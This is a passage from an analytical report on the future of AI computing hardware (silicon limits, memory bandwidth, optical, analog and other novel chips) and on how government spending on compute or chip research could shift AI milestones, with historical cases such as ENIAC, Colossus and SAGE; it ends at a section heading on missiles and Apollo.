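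How much more energy-efficient silicon can get depends heavily on voltage. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today, and Ho and colleagues allow for 0.1 to 0.6 volts in future. Energy in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so 0.1 volts would cut it 49-fold and 0.6 volts only 1.4-fold. With the roadmap's voltage and gate spacing, energy per wire would fall only 1.7-fold. Sandia's *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a talk that argues for a different kind of circuit, puts conventional silicon only about tenfold from its low-level energy limits. The 207-fold figure is a plausible physical estimate, but it isn't an industry plan.

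The energy limit has also had little effect on the price of computing so far. Ho and colleagues compare the H100's price of $30,000 with about $3,000 for five years of electricity to run it. If the chips became free, computing at the same efficiency would be about 11 times cheaper, and further savings would have to come from using less energy.

### Memory bandwidth and heat

A chip can multiply only as fast as numbers arrive from memory. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak speed of AI hardware rose 60,000-fold over 20 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move to and from memory, rose only 100-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips rose only 30-fold.

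Moving data also uses more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an operation on it takes about 0.15. A chip therefore has to use each number many times after fetching it.

Rubin can perform 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and read 19.2 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, so it needs about 900 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. When a language model writes text for a single user, it uses each one-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition per token, which would keep those units busy about 0.2% of the time. Companies therefore serve many users at once, so they can use each weight many times per read. Training also reuses weights heavily, so memory bandwidth limits it less.

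The main obstacles to higher memory bandwidth are packaging and cost, and no physical constant sets a simple ceiling on it. A stack of high-bandwidth memory, the type in AI chips, moved 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and moves 2,048 in 2026, a gain of about 24% a year. But Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the price of this memory per unit of bandwidth rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025. Response time has been even harder to improve than bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth grows two to three times per chip generation, while the memory's response time has not improved.

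Ma and Patterson estimate that placing processors next to memory could give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, and that putting them on the memory chip itself could give five to ten times. The second approach would require programmers to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried filling whole chips with fast memory. Language models soon became too large for it, so both companies had to add external memory.

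Heat also limits these designs, because stacked layers have less surface area to release it. The limit depends on the cooling system, so the remaining headroom is not fixed. The H100 draws 700 watts, or about 86 watts per square centimetre, and Rubin draws around three times as much total power. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes racks that use 120 kilowatts and reports that bursts of activity in language models cause microsecond power spikes, which force operators to run chips below full speed.

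### The move to graphics chips and matrix units

The last big change in AI hardware began around 2012, when researchers moved from general processors to graphics chips. A general processor follows a few streams of instructions quickly, while a graphics chip does thousands of simple calculations at once. Manufacturers later added matrix units, which only multiply blocks of numbers, and AI developers switched to numbers with fewer bits.

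Gholami and colleagues put the peak speed of general processors about an order of magnitude below that of AI chips. Nvidia's specifications for a single Rubin chip show the later gains.

| Type of arithmetic | Operations per second | Compared with general-purpose 32-bit units |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 0.13 × 10¹⁵ | 1× |
| Shortened 32-bit, matrix units | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 15× |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 31× |
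| 8-bit, matrix units | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 135× |
| 4-bit, matrix units | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 269× |

A 4-bit number is an eighth as long as a 32-bit one, so adjusting for length, as Epoch AI's bit-operations measure does, reduces the 269-fold gain to 34-fold.

Even so, the long-run data show no jump. The informal list of cheapest hardware, described in "Whether a trend carries over to new kinds of machine", covers the whole period, and each hundredfold gain took longer than the one before. Epoch AI's hardware database leaves out general processors, so it can't show the first step. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) finds that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grew steadily by 36% a year, and that matrix units and shorter number formats added to this growth.

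AI researchers who switched from general processors to graphics chips got a sudden gain. But graphics chips had been improving for years before AI researchers bought them, so the jump came from the switch. This history supports the modest version of the continuity claim, because computing power per dollar kept growing through new designs when older ones slowed. It also suggests that the industry needs to keep introducing new designs just to stay on trend.

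Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten numbers below 4 bits, so part of that supply has run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 gave roughly an eightfold gain, or about 23% a year if spread over a decade. Epoch AI's 49% yearly trend in price-performance already adjusts for the length of numbers, so it could continue while multiplications per dollar grow more slowly than before.

### Why a thousandfold faster multiplier isn't enough

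Amdahl's law, the formula for the overall gain when only part of the cost improves, applies to time in the same way. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, 90 of them spent on multiplication. A multiplier 1,000 times as fast would cut those 90 days to about two hours. The other ten days would remain, so the run would take 10.09 days, making it 9.9 times as fast overall. Even an infinitely fast multiplier would make it only ten times as fast. For the whole run to be 100 times as fast, the thousandfold multiplier would have to speed up work that took 99.1% of the original time.

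New hardware often also adds work. If converting data for the new device took five days, the run would last 15.09 days, and the speed-up would fall to 6.6-fold. A faster multiplier would make almost no difference when a chip generates text for one user, because the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

### Optical computing

An optical processor encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of light and sends the light through a network of tiny components that split and recombine it. The output light represents the product of a matrix and a list of numbers. An electronic chip uses energy for every multiplication, so doubling the width and height of a matrix roughly quadruples the energy. In an optical processor, most of the energy goes into getting data in and out, and that energy only doubles.

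Lightmatter built one of the most capable optical processors in 2025. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), or 0.84 trillion per joule. Rubin performs 8 to 10 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about ten times as many. Another optical processor from 2025 achieved 2.38 trillion per joule and responded in three nanoseconds, but on a different kind of problem.

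Conversion is the main obstacle. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model the power of the converters between digital and optical signals as

power = constant × 2^*b* × *f*

where *b* is the number of bits and *f* is the number of conversions per second. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes 16 times the power. Optical components are also large. *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing* (2026) reports that optical processors typically take up about 100 times the area of comparable analog electronic circuits.

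Some designs don't suit language models. Attention, the step that compares tokens with each other, multiplies two matrices that both change with the text. One common optical design has to be reset for each new matrix, and working out the settings for a 12 × 12 matrix can take an ordinary processor about 1.5 milliseconds. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a newer design that can change both matrices quickly was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, the main AI chip of the previous generation, but nobody has yet shown this in a complete machine.

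Investors had put over $4 billion into optical computing start-ups by May 2026, although there is little evidence for a complete system. In *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 16 recent papers in which optics took over part of an AI model. None reported speed or energy in a way that isolated what the optics contributed. They propose replacing the optical part with a standard digital one that does the task equally well, then comparing the time and energy per answer. They recommend the same test for other analog hardware.

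Light will probably help AI first by carrying data between chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Lightmatter's optical link, which carries 114 trillion bits a second, as an early product. The link would relieve the communication bottleneck without using light for arithmetic.

### Analog in-memory and neuromorphic chips

Analog in-memory computing avoids fetching weights by doing the multiplication where they are stored. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the chip gets a sum of products in one step.

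An IBM chip from 2023 with 35 million such cells performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, somewhat more than Rubin's rated 8-bit figure. The cells are noisy, but in 2025 IBM researchers and colleagues retrained small language models to tolerate simulated analog noise, and the models did about as well as digital ones with 4-bit weights. These chips also need converters, so extra precision takes many more resources. Training would be harder than running a finished model because it constantly rewrites the weights. Zhu and colleagues note that phase-change memory, the type in IBM's chip, wears out with rewriting.

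Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely than conventional chips do. Their artificial neurons send brief signals only when something changes, so inactive parts use little energy. Sharma estimates that the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, 50 to 5,000 times his figure for AI hardware in real use. The range is wide because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain.

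Intel's Hala Point, the largest system in the survey of AI accelerators, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps memory beside the arithmetic as the brain does, was up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on image tasks. Neither result is much evidence about training language models. Those models use dense multiplication, with most numbers active at once, so chips can save less energy by leaving idle parts off. They also need far more memory than fits beside the arithmetic on one chip, as Cerebras and Groq found.

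### Thermodynamic, superconducting and reversible chips

Ordinary chips use extra energy to suppress random noise. Thermodynamic or probabilistic chips use the noise to generate random samples, which some AI models need in large numbers. The company Extropic estimated in 2025 that its design could match a graphics chip on a simple image-generation test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. That was a projection for a small model built to suit the hardware. Language models generate text mainly by multiplying matrices and need only one random choice per token, so to benefit from these chips, developers would have to find a different kind of model that performed equally well.

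Superconducting chips carry current without resistance, usually at about 4 K, but cooling them offsets some of the energy they save. Even a perfect refrigerator needs (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules to move one joule of heat from 4 K to room temperature, and real ones need several times more. A superconducting chip must therefore use hundreds of times less energy than a silicon one to break even once cooling is included. Engineers have built small superconducting processors, but dense superconducting memory remains a problem, and AI work needs a lot of memory.

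Reversible logic is a way around Landauer's limit, which applies only when a chip erases information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that such gates also need circuits that recover the energy in their wires. In 2025 Vaire Computing tested a chip that recovered part of this energy.

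The energy lost in such a circuit is roughly inversely proportional to the time each step takes. If every step took ten times as long, the circuit would lose a tenth of the energy, but the owner would need ten times as many chips to finish on time. At H100 prices, the owner would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible logic will make economic sense for AI only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or if power is the scarce resource.

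### Chips with one model built in

A chip can also save energy and time by doing less. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a basic 16-bit multiplier might need only 4,800. Much of the difference comes from supporting other number formats, but they estimate that overhead still accounts for about a factor of ten.

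The most extreme approach is to build one model's weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. In February 2026 the company Taalas announced a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built in and reported about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. This approach directly addresses the memory bottleneck and requires the fewest new manufacturing methods of all the candidates. But a larger model would need many chips, all of which would become obsolete once a better model came out.

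Such a chip can't train the model inside it, because training changes the weights. It could affect AI timelines indirectly by generating training data or running AI research assistants cheaply, but the built-in model would have to stay useful long enough to repay the chip's cost.

### From laboratory device to mass production

New hardware can also take decades to reach mass production. One example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest features on advanced chips. Researchers at the Japanese company NTT projected the first images with EUV light in 1986. The Dutch company ASML shipped prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with its machines around 2019. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so engineers had to develop vacuum chambers, special mirrors and a much brighter light source. Getting from the first images to mass production took about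 33 years, even though chipmakers wanted the method and it fitted into their existing factories.

A new AI chip can take less time if existing factories can make it. Graphics chips had an advantage because the games market had already paid for the factories and the early software. An optical or superconducting processor would not have that advantage, and might still depend on scarce parts. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines.

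AI workloads can also change while engineers are building hardware for them. Cerebras and Groq chose on-chip memory before language models became enormous, and many optical designs suited the image-recognition networks that were common before attention-based models. Even successful chips don't stay at the frontier for long. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

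AI can already speed up parts of chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months, although other researchers disputed the comparison. So far Nvidia's release cycle has not become shorter. The A100 came out in 2020, the H100 in 2022, the B200 in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Nvidia may have used the time saved to design more complicated chips, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 arrived too late to influence Rubin much.

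Amdahl's law applies to this delay too. If a new machine needs two years of design and six years of factory development, testing and software, instant design would cut the total from eight years to six. AI could probably shorten the software stage too, since coding agents can rewrite programs for unfamiliar chips and check the results against those of the original programs. Factory development is harder to speed up because engineers have to build equipment and run physical tests.

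## When government money shifts dates and when it changes the growth rate

Computing hardware bought with public money helps AI developers as soon as the machines are running, and the results of publicly funded research remain after the funding stops. Either kind of spending can bring each later milestone forward by the same amount of time, but only under certain conditions.

### Buying computing

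Extra spending brings milestones forward in the same way as a hardware gain. If a government multiplies spending on the largest training run by *m* and keeps it at that multiple, every later milestone arrives ln *m* ÷ ln *G* years earlier. At the cautious baseline of *G* = 12, doubling spending gains 0.69 ÷ 2.48 = 0.28 years, or 3.3 months.

A lasting rise in spending growth would instead shorten every wait by the same proportion. Spending grows about 2.7-fold a year in that baseline. If public money raised this to 3.2-fold, *G* would rise from 12 to 14.4, and the waits would shrink by about 7%.

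| Increase in effective compute the milestone needs | Wait with no programme | Months gained if the budget doubles once | Months gained if spending grows 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 11 months | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.8 years | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 million-fold | 5.6 years | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 billion-fold | 8.3 years | 3.3 | 6.8 |

A one-off doubling of the budget saves more time on milestones up to about four years away, and faster budget growth saves more on later ones. But a budget that grows 3.2-fold a year is over 100 times as large after four years, so no government could keep this up for long. Once spending growth returned to its old rate, the lead would stay fixed, like the gain from a one-off budget increase.

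For the shift to stay constant, public money must also grow as fast as private money. Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on computing, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and a government adds $100 billion a year. The budget is then 3.5 times as large, which gives a six-month lead. If the developer's own spending grows 2.7-fold a year and the government's contribution stays at $100 billion, the lead falls to about three months after one year and six weeks after two.

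Buying computing also adds little capacity that lasts after the programme ends. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, assumes that the stock of AI hardware loses 30% of its capacity each year through failures and obsolescence. At that rate, half of any extra computing is gone in a little over two years.

The effect of an American "AI Manhattan Project" would depend heavily on who gets the chips. Berg and Ho found that the proposed $244 billion a year was about what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia hardware. Most of the project's lead would therefore come from putting the country's chips into one training run, which would make the largest run four to five times as big. The industry's capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so an extra $244 billion spread evenly across it would gain only about a month.

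Their two-year estimate is also a lead in training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead is a factor of 16. Effective compute grows by that factor in 13 months at *G* = 12.

### A model of research

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

progress rate = θ × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, such as computing per dollar, and the progress rate is its proportional growth per year. *S* is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much the progress rate rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress rate, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by only 1.4 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1, a technology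 that has become ten times better needs 1.6 times the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate *n*. Progress can be steady only if the growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which requires

long-run growth = λ × *n* ÷ β

This formula includes the growth rate of research but not the amount. So if a government multiplies research effort by *m* forever, the technology's long-run growth rate stays the same. The size of the lead can be derived in four steps.

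1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation and show that *A*^β increases in proportion to the accumulated total of *S*^λ.
2. On the steady path without the programme, *A*^β after *t* years is its starting value times e^(λ*nt*).
3. With the programme, each year's addition is *m*^λ times as large, so *A*^β after *t* years is its starting value times 1 + *m*^λ × (e^(λ*nt*) − 1).
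4. The lead is the extra time the old path would need to reach that level:

lead after *t* years = ln[*m*^λ − (*m*^λ − 1) × e^(−λ*nt*)] ÷ (λ*n*)

As *t* increases, the exponential term disappears and the lead approaches its maximum of

ln *m* ÷ *n* years

Research effort would have grown by a factor of *m* on its own in ln *m* ÷ *n* years, so the programme gives researchers those resources that many years earlier. The lead can never be longer than that.

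Extra government funding for research moves a technology's progress ahead by a fixed amount of time if progress gets harder as the technology improves, if research effort would otherwise have grown at a constant rate, if the extra funding keeps pace with that growth, and if the technology doesn't itself do the research. Even then, the lead is constant only in the long run.

If λ is zero, the equation gives the exogenous growth that the continuity claim describes. The amount of research then makes no difference, so public research money doesn't make advances arrive any sooner.

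### Doubling chip research

Chips are a good test because both their progress and the effort behind it have long records. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, a logarithmic rate of 35% a year. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

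With *n* = 0.068, permanently doubling chip research would eventually put chips 0.69 ÷ 0.068 = 10.2 years ahead of their old path. If λ is 1, the rate of progress doubles at first, so chips gain almost a full year in the first year. Each improvement makes the next one harder, so each year's gain is smaller than the last. After five years the lead is 3.7 years, a little over a third of the total.

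To convert a lead in chips into years of AI progress, we assume that the price-performance of AI chips responds to research the way transistor counts have. Price-performance grows 49% a year, so a year of chip progress equals ln 1.49 ÷ ln 12 = 0.16 years of AI progress, or about two months. The table gives the lead in chips and, after the comma, the gain for AI milestones.

| Years after research doubles | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 |
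|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 years, 7 months | 2.8 years, 5 months | 1.5 years, 3 months |
| 10 | 5.9 years, 11 months | 4.7 years, 9 months | 2.7 years, 5 months |
| 20 | 8.2 years, 16 months | 7.1 years, 14 months | 4.6 years, 9 months |
| Eventually | 10.2 years, 20 months | 10.2 years, 20 months | 10.2 years, 20 months |

The value of λ doesn't affect the final lead, but it strongly affects how much of that lead comes in time to be useful. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their main value and 0.75 as a check. *GATE*'s starting point for research labour is 0.4, a figure that comes from a study of a chess program.

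The lead after five years depends less on how research effort is measured than the final lead does. In other industry-wide measures that Bloom and colleagues report, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold. The final lead would be 14 years with the 8-fold rise and 9 years with the 26-fold rise. With λ = 1, the lead after five years would still be between 3.6 and 4.0 years.

These figures are optimistic because the equation has no delay between funding and results. In practice, researchers have to finish their work, engineers design it into a product, and buyers replace their machines. Better hardware also affects only newly bought chips, whereas a better algorithm can run on all the chips a company already owns.

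GATE puts worldwide spending on hardware research at roughly $100 billion a year, so doubling chip research would cost another $100 billion in the first year and more in each later year. If $100 billion were instead spent on computing for a single developer with a $40 billion budget, that developer would gain about six months as soon as the machines were running, though the lead would soon shrink and nobody else would share it.

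If the government doubled chip research for five years and then withdrew, chips would be 3.7 years ahead of where they would otherwise have been when the programme ended. The knowledge would remain, but the lead would shrink because research would have become harder and effort would be back at its old level. The lead would be 2.7 years five years after the programme ended, and 1.5 years ten years after that. The shift from a temporary research programme therefore fades, but much more slowly than the shift from a temporary purchase of computing.

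A government could instead make research effort grow faster. Raising that growth from 6.8% to 7.8% a year would eventually lift chip progress from 35% to about 40% a year, and chips would get further and further ahead of where they would otherwise have been, without limit. With λ = 1, they would be only six weeks ahead after five years, five months ahead after ten and 2.6 years ahead after thirty. The six-week lead in chips after five years would bring AI forward by about a week. For AI milestones expected within a decade, a one-off increase in research would bring the dates forward far more than a permanently higher growth rate that starts from today's level.

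### Funding research on algorithms

The same formula gives a smaller but faster shift for algorithms, because AI research effort has grown much faster than chip research. In computer vision (tasks such as recognising images), figures in Erdil and colleagues imply that the number of researchers publishing papers doubled about every 13 months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, doubling research effort could put algorithms at most 13 months ahead. If λ is 1, more than three quarters of that lead comes within two years.

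Algorithms improving threefold a year account for 44% of the growth in effective compute at *G* = 12. A 13-month lead in algorithms therefore amounts to nearly six months of AI progress, close to what doubling chip research would give after five years. But counts of published authors are a crude measure because they leave out the computing used for experiments and much of the unpublished work at AI companies.

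### Could more research raise growth permanently?

In some models of economic growth, β is zero, so progress doesn't get harder as the technology improves. Multiplying research effort by *m* then multiplies the growth rate by *m*^λ for as long as the funding lasts, and each year the technology gets further ahead of where it would have been without the extra funding.

The history of chips is strong evidence against this for silicon. If β had been zero and λ one, the 18-fold rise in research since 1971 would have raised chip progress from 35% a year to over 600%, but progress stayed roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity in most of their other cases, including crop yields and medicine. Chips had the smallest β of the cases they could compare, about 0.2, against more than 3 for the American economy.

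Defenders of permanent growth effects reply that the extra researchers may have been spread over more products, with the number working on each staying the same. Bloom and colleagues studied single products and industries for this reason, and still found that research productivity fell. They acknowledge that inventing entirely new kinds of product might not get harder even though improving existing ones does, but they think this unlikely. Their chip data can't settle the question for computing, because the data cover only silicon since 1971. A programme that produced a successor to silicon might restart progress at a point where improvements were still easy to find.

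Older estimates of β vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several, many of them based on patents. One study of developed countries gives values from slightly below zero to almost one, depending on the method. Values near zero would support permanent growth effects, but a change in the law can raise patent counts without any increase in useful ideas.

A more basic problem is that λ is hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues fitted the research equation to American productivity from 1948 to 2014 and couldn't rule out that λ was zero. Research and productivity had both risen so steadily that the 66 yearly changes were only about as informative as three independent ones. The chip data have the same weakness. Effort grew steadily and chips improved steadily, which could mean either that growing effort offset growing difficulty or that chips would have improved anyway.

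The second explanation is hard to believe in its extreme form, since designing chips requires engineers. But we can't tell from the record alone how much sooner better chips would arrive if a government doubled the number of engineers, so the leads in the table depend on assumed values of λ. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that effort matters for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its testing activity rose and fell enough for them to separate the effect of testing from the effect of time passing.

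### Crowding out and shortages

The calculations so far assume that doubling combined public and private spending doubles research. But companies may cut their own research when a government pays for it. If the government spends as much as companies did before, and companies cut 50 cents of their own spending for every public dollar, total research rises by only half. The maximum gain from chips then falls from 10.2 years to 6.0.

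Companies are less likely to cut their own spending when public money pays for research they wouldn't have funded. A company bears the full cost of its research, but rivals often get part of the benefit by copying or building on the results. *GATE* has an optional setting that represents this by making investors undervalue research, so they do too little of it. Basic research on materials or chip design probably displaces less private money than a subsidy for a product a company was already developing.

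A shortage of engineers also reduces the effect. If a programme grows faster than universities can train people, much of its money goes into higher pay for existing researchers. Under GATE's default settings, a 1% increase in spending buys only 0.35% more research labour, so doubling the money buys 27% more. Chips could then get at most 3.6 years ahead. With λ at 0.4 as well, they would be less than six months ahead after five years, which would bring AI forward by less than one month. Bloom and colleagues expect such effects to be weaker when research expands gradually, so a slow, sustained increase should buy more research per dollar than an emergency programme.

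A government buying computing is limited by shortages of factories and power. GATE cites a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average to go from construction to production, depending on the region. Until new factories open, a government mostly competes with companies for the same chips. GATE represents this with a cost that rises steeply as buyers try to expand faster. At its default settings, increasing the world's AI computing by half in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price per unit, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. Doubling the spending needed for the 50% increase would buy only 36% more computing.

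Those defaults are probably too steep. World AI computing has been more than doubling every year. At that pace, the formula implies prices over ten times normal, but the actual cost of computing has kept falling. Supply is much less flexible over a year or so than over five years, however. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons training compute might depart from its current trend.

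Power may be easier to secure than chips if a government is willing to take it from other users. Berg and Ho calculate that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. American companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it prioritise orders, to supply its own project first. But much of that power was already meant for data centres, so the project would partly take electricity from other AI developers.

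Some delays remain even with enough money, chips and power. Before training a much larger model, a developer has to run smaller experiments to check that the method still works at the new scale. Berg and Ho's estimate doesn't include the time these experiments take or the effect of the project's own demand on chip prices.

### When AI does the research

The fixed-shift result fails if research effort depends on the technology it improves. AI algorithms are the clearest example. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI algorithms, using a fixed supply of chips. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. The research equation becomes

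progress rate = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next and growth becomes superexponential. If β is larger, progress slows even though AI is doing the work.

Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio λ ÷ β for several kinds of software. A ratio above one means acceleration. They found 0.83 for Stockfish and 1.44 for computer vision (90% range 0.82 to 2.42). For the amount of experience AI systems need to learn by trial and error, the estimate was 1.58 (range 0.46 to 3.67). These estimates make acceleration plausible but don't establish it. They may also overstate the effect of adding AI researchers, because some past progress came from more computing power for experiments.

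When AI does the research, a temporary government research programme can produce a lead that lasts. The better algorithms it produces are used to do the next round of research, so all later progress arrives earlier by the same amount of time. If growth is accelerating, that constant lead in months becomes a widening lead in ability.

A lasting increase in resources has a larger effect. Permanently doubling the chips available for AI research makes every stage of progress 2^λ times as fast. If λ is 0.4, progress is 1.32 times as fast and every remaining wait is 24% shorter. A milestone one year away arrives three months sooner, and one four years away arrives nearly a year sooner. More distant milestones move forward by more, whether or not progress is accelerating. These results assume that the supply of chips is otherwise fixed. If it would have grown at a steady rate *c* anyway, the doubling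 can't bring a milestone forward by more than ln 2 ÷ *c* years.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, lets AI speed up hardware research as well as software research. Davidson used it to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the model, reaching that level took about 12 years with only human researchers and growing budgets, and about five years when AI also automated research and raised economic output. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from under one year to over 12.

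On these figures, a tenfold hardware gain covers one of the four orders of magnitude and saves an average of three years without AI's help, or 15 months with it. But progress with AI's help starts slowly and speeds up, so a tenfold gain saves more than 15 months at the beginning and less near the end. A government would therefore get more from its money by spending it early.

In *GATE*, automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. This removes the ceiling of ln 2 ÷ *c*, because the growth rate of the chip supply now depends on AI. An early public investment could raise output, which could then pay for more computing without further public money.

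Several features of GATE weaken that loop. In the model, investors fund research, and at the default settings doubling the funding speeds up progress by only 10%. GATE also caps improvement from 2025 levels at 100,000-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms, and progress slows as either one approaches its cap. But it leaves out AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy, and that effect could make output grow faster. It also assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so it can't show whether private developers would respond to a public programme by spending more or less.

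## What government programmes have done to computing progress

The fastest sustained progress in computing began while governments were paying for almost every electronic computer. The Second World War is the hardest case to explain under the fixed-shift claim, which holds that public money only changes when advances happen.

### Wartime computers

Britain's Post Office built Colossus for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where it started work in early 1944. The United States Army backed ENIAC in 1943 because it needed artillery tables faster than people could calculate them. ENIAC cost about $750,000, according to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011). Nordhaus's best estimate is that the cost of computing began to fall quickly in 1944, the year Colossus started work.

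The Harvard historian Matthew Hersch goes too far, if taken literally, when he argues in Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) that the electronic digital computer "would not exist" without American government support. By 1942 John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry at Iowa State College had nearly finished an electronic machine for solving equations, on a few thousand dollars mainly from a private foundation. Tommy Flowers, who designed Colossus, had learned before the war to run thousands of vacuum tubes reliably in telephone equipment. IBM began selling a vacuum-tube multiplier to ordinary businesses in 1946. There was also plenty of demand for faster calculation. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made 910,000 calculating machines by 1920, most of them in the previous ten years.

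A more defensible version of Hersch's view is that governments got large electronic computers built years before any company would have paid for one. If so, the wartime programmes brought later progress forward by a fixed number of years, even though the growth rate changed at the time. If companies alone would have started the fast fall in cost ten years later, every later price would have arrived ten years late. At the rate of the first post-war decade, computing would then have cost about 90 times as much on any given date.

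Public money may instead have permanently raised the growth rate. If cost would have fallen at a logarithmic rate of 35% a year without the programmes, rather than 45%, they put computing six years ahead after 20 years and 17 years ahead after 60.

We can't observe how computing would have progressed without the programmes, but we can check whether progress slowed as governments withdrew. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) estimates that government funding made up about three-quarters of the American computer field in the 1950s. By 1966, federal installations were at most 10% of the country's computers, according to Mowery. The cost of computing fell at a logarithmic rate of 45% a year in the first post-war decade, 22% in the decade after 1975 and 74% in the decade after that, so the rate of decline did not follow the government's share. It seems that governments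 started the industry early and commercial demand then kept it going. The early funding might still have permanently raised the rate of progress by training a generation of engineers, and the cost data can't rule this out. But several other electronic projects were already under way, so a head start of five or ten years seems more plausible than one of several decades.

The sums were small by later standards. Mowery lists 19 federally funded computers up to 1955, and those with known costs total roughly $17 million. Openness may have mattered as much as money. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so few engineers could build on it. John von Neumann's 1945 report on EDVAC, ENIAC's successor, circulated so widely that Army lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable, which left universities and companies free to copy them.

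### SAGE and magnetic memory

SAGE, an American air-defence network of the 1950s, connected radars to computers at 23 sites. The National Research Council puts its cost at $8 billion to $12 billion. By the time the Air Force finished installing it in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main Soviet threat.

The project grew out of Whirlwind, a computer at MIT that cost the Navy $3.6 million and the Air Force $13.8 million. The Navy had planned to cut Whirlwind's yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951, but Air Force money saved the computer. Whirlwind's engineers then developed magnetic-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetised ring. Within five years, core memory had replaced every other kind of computer memory. An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA were working on similar devices, so Whirlwind probably brought core memory forward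 by a few years at most.

SAGE had a clearer effect on which companies and workers led the industry. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned over $500 million, which helped make IBM the world's largest computer maker. The organisation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. But worldwide progress does not appear to have sped up, since the cost of computing fell slightly more slowly between 1955 and 1965 than in the decade before.

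### Missiles, Apollo and the first chips

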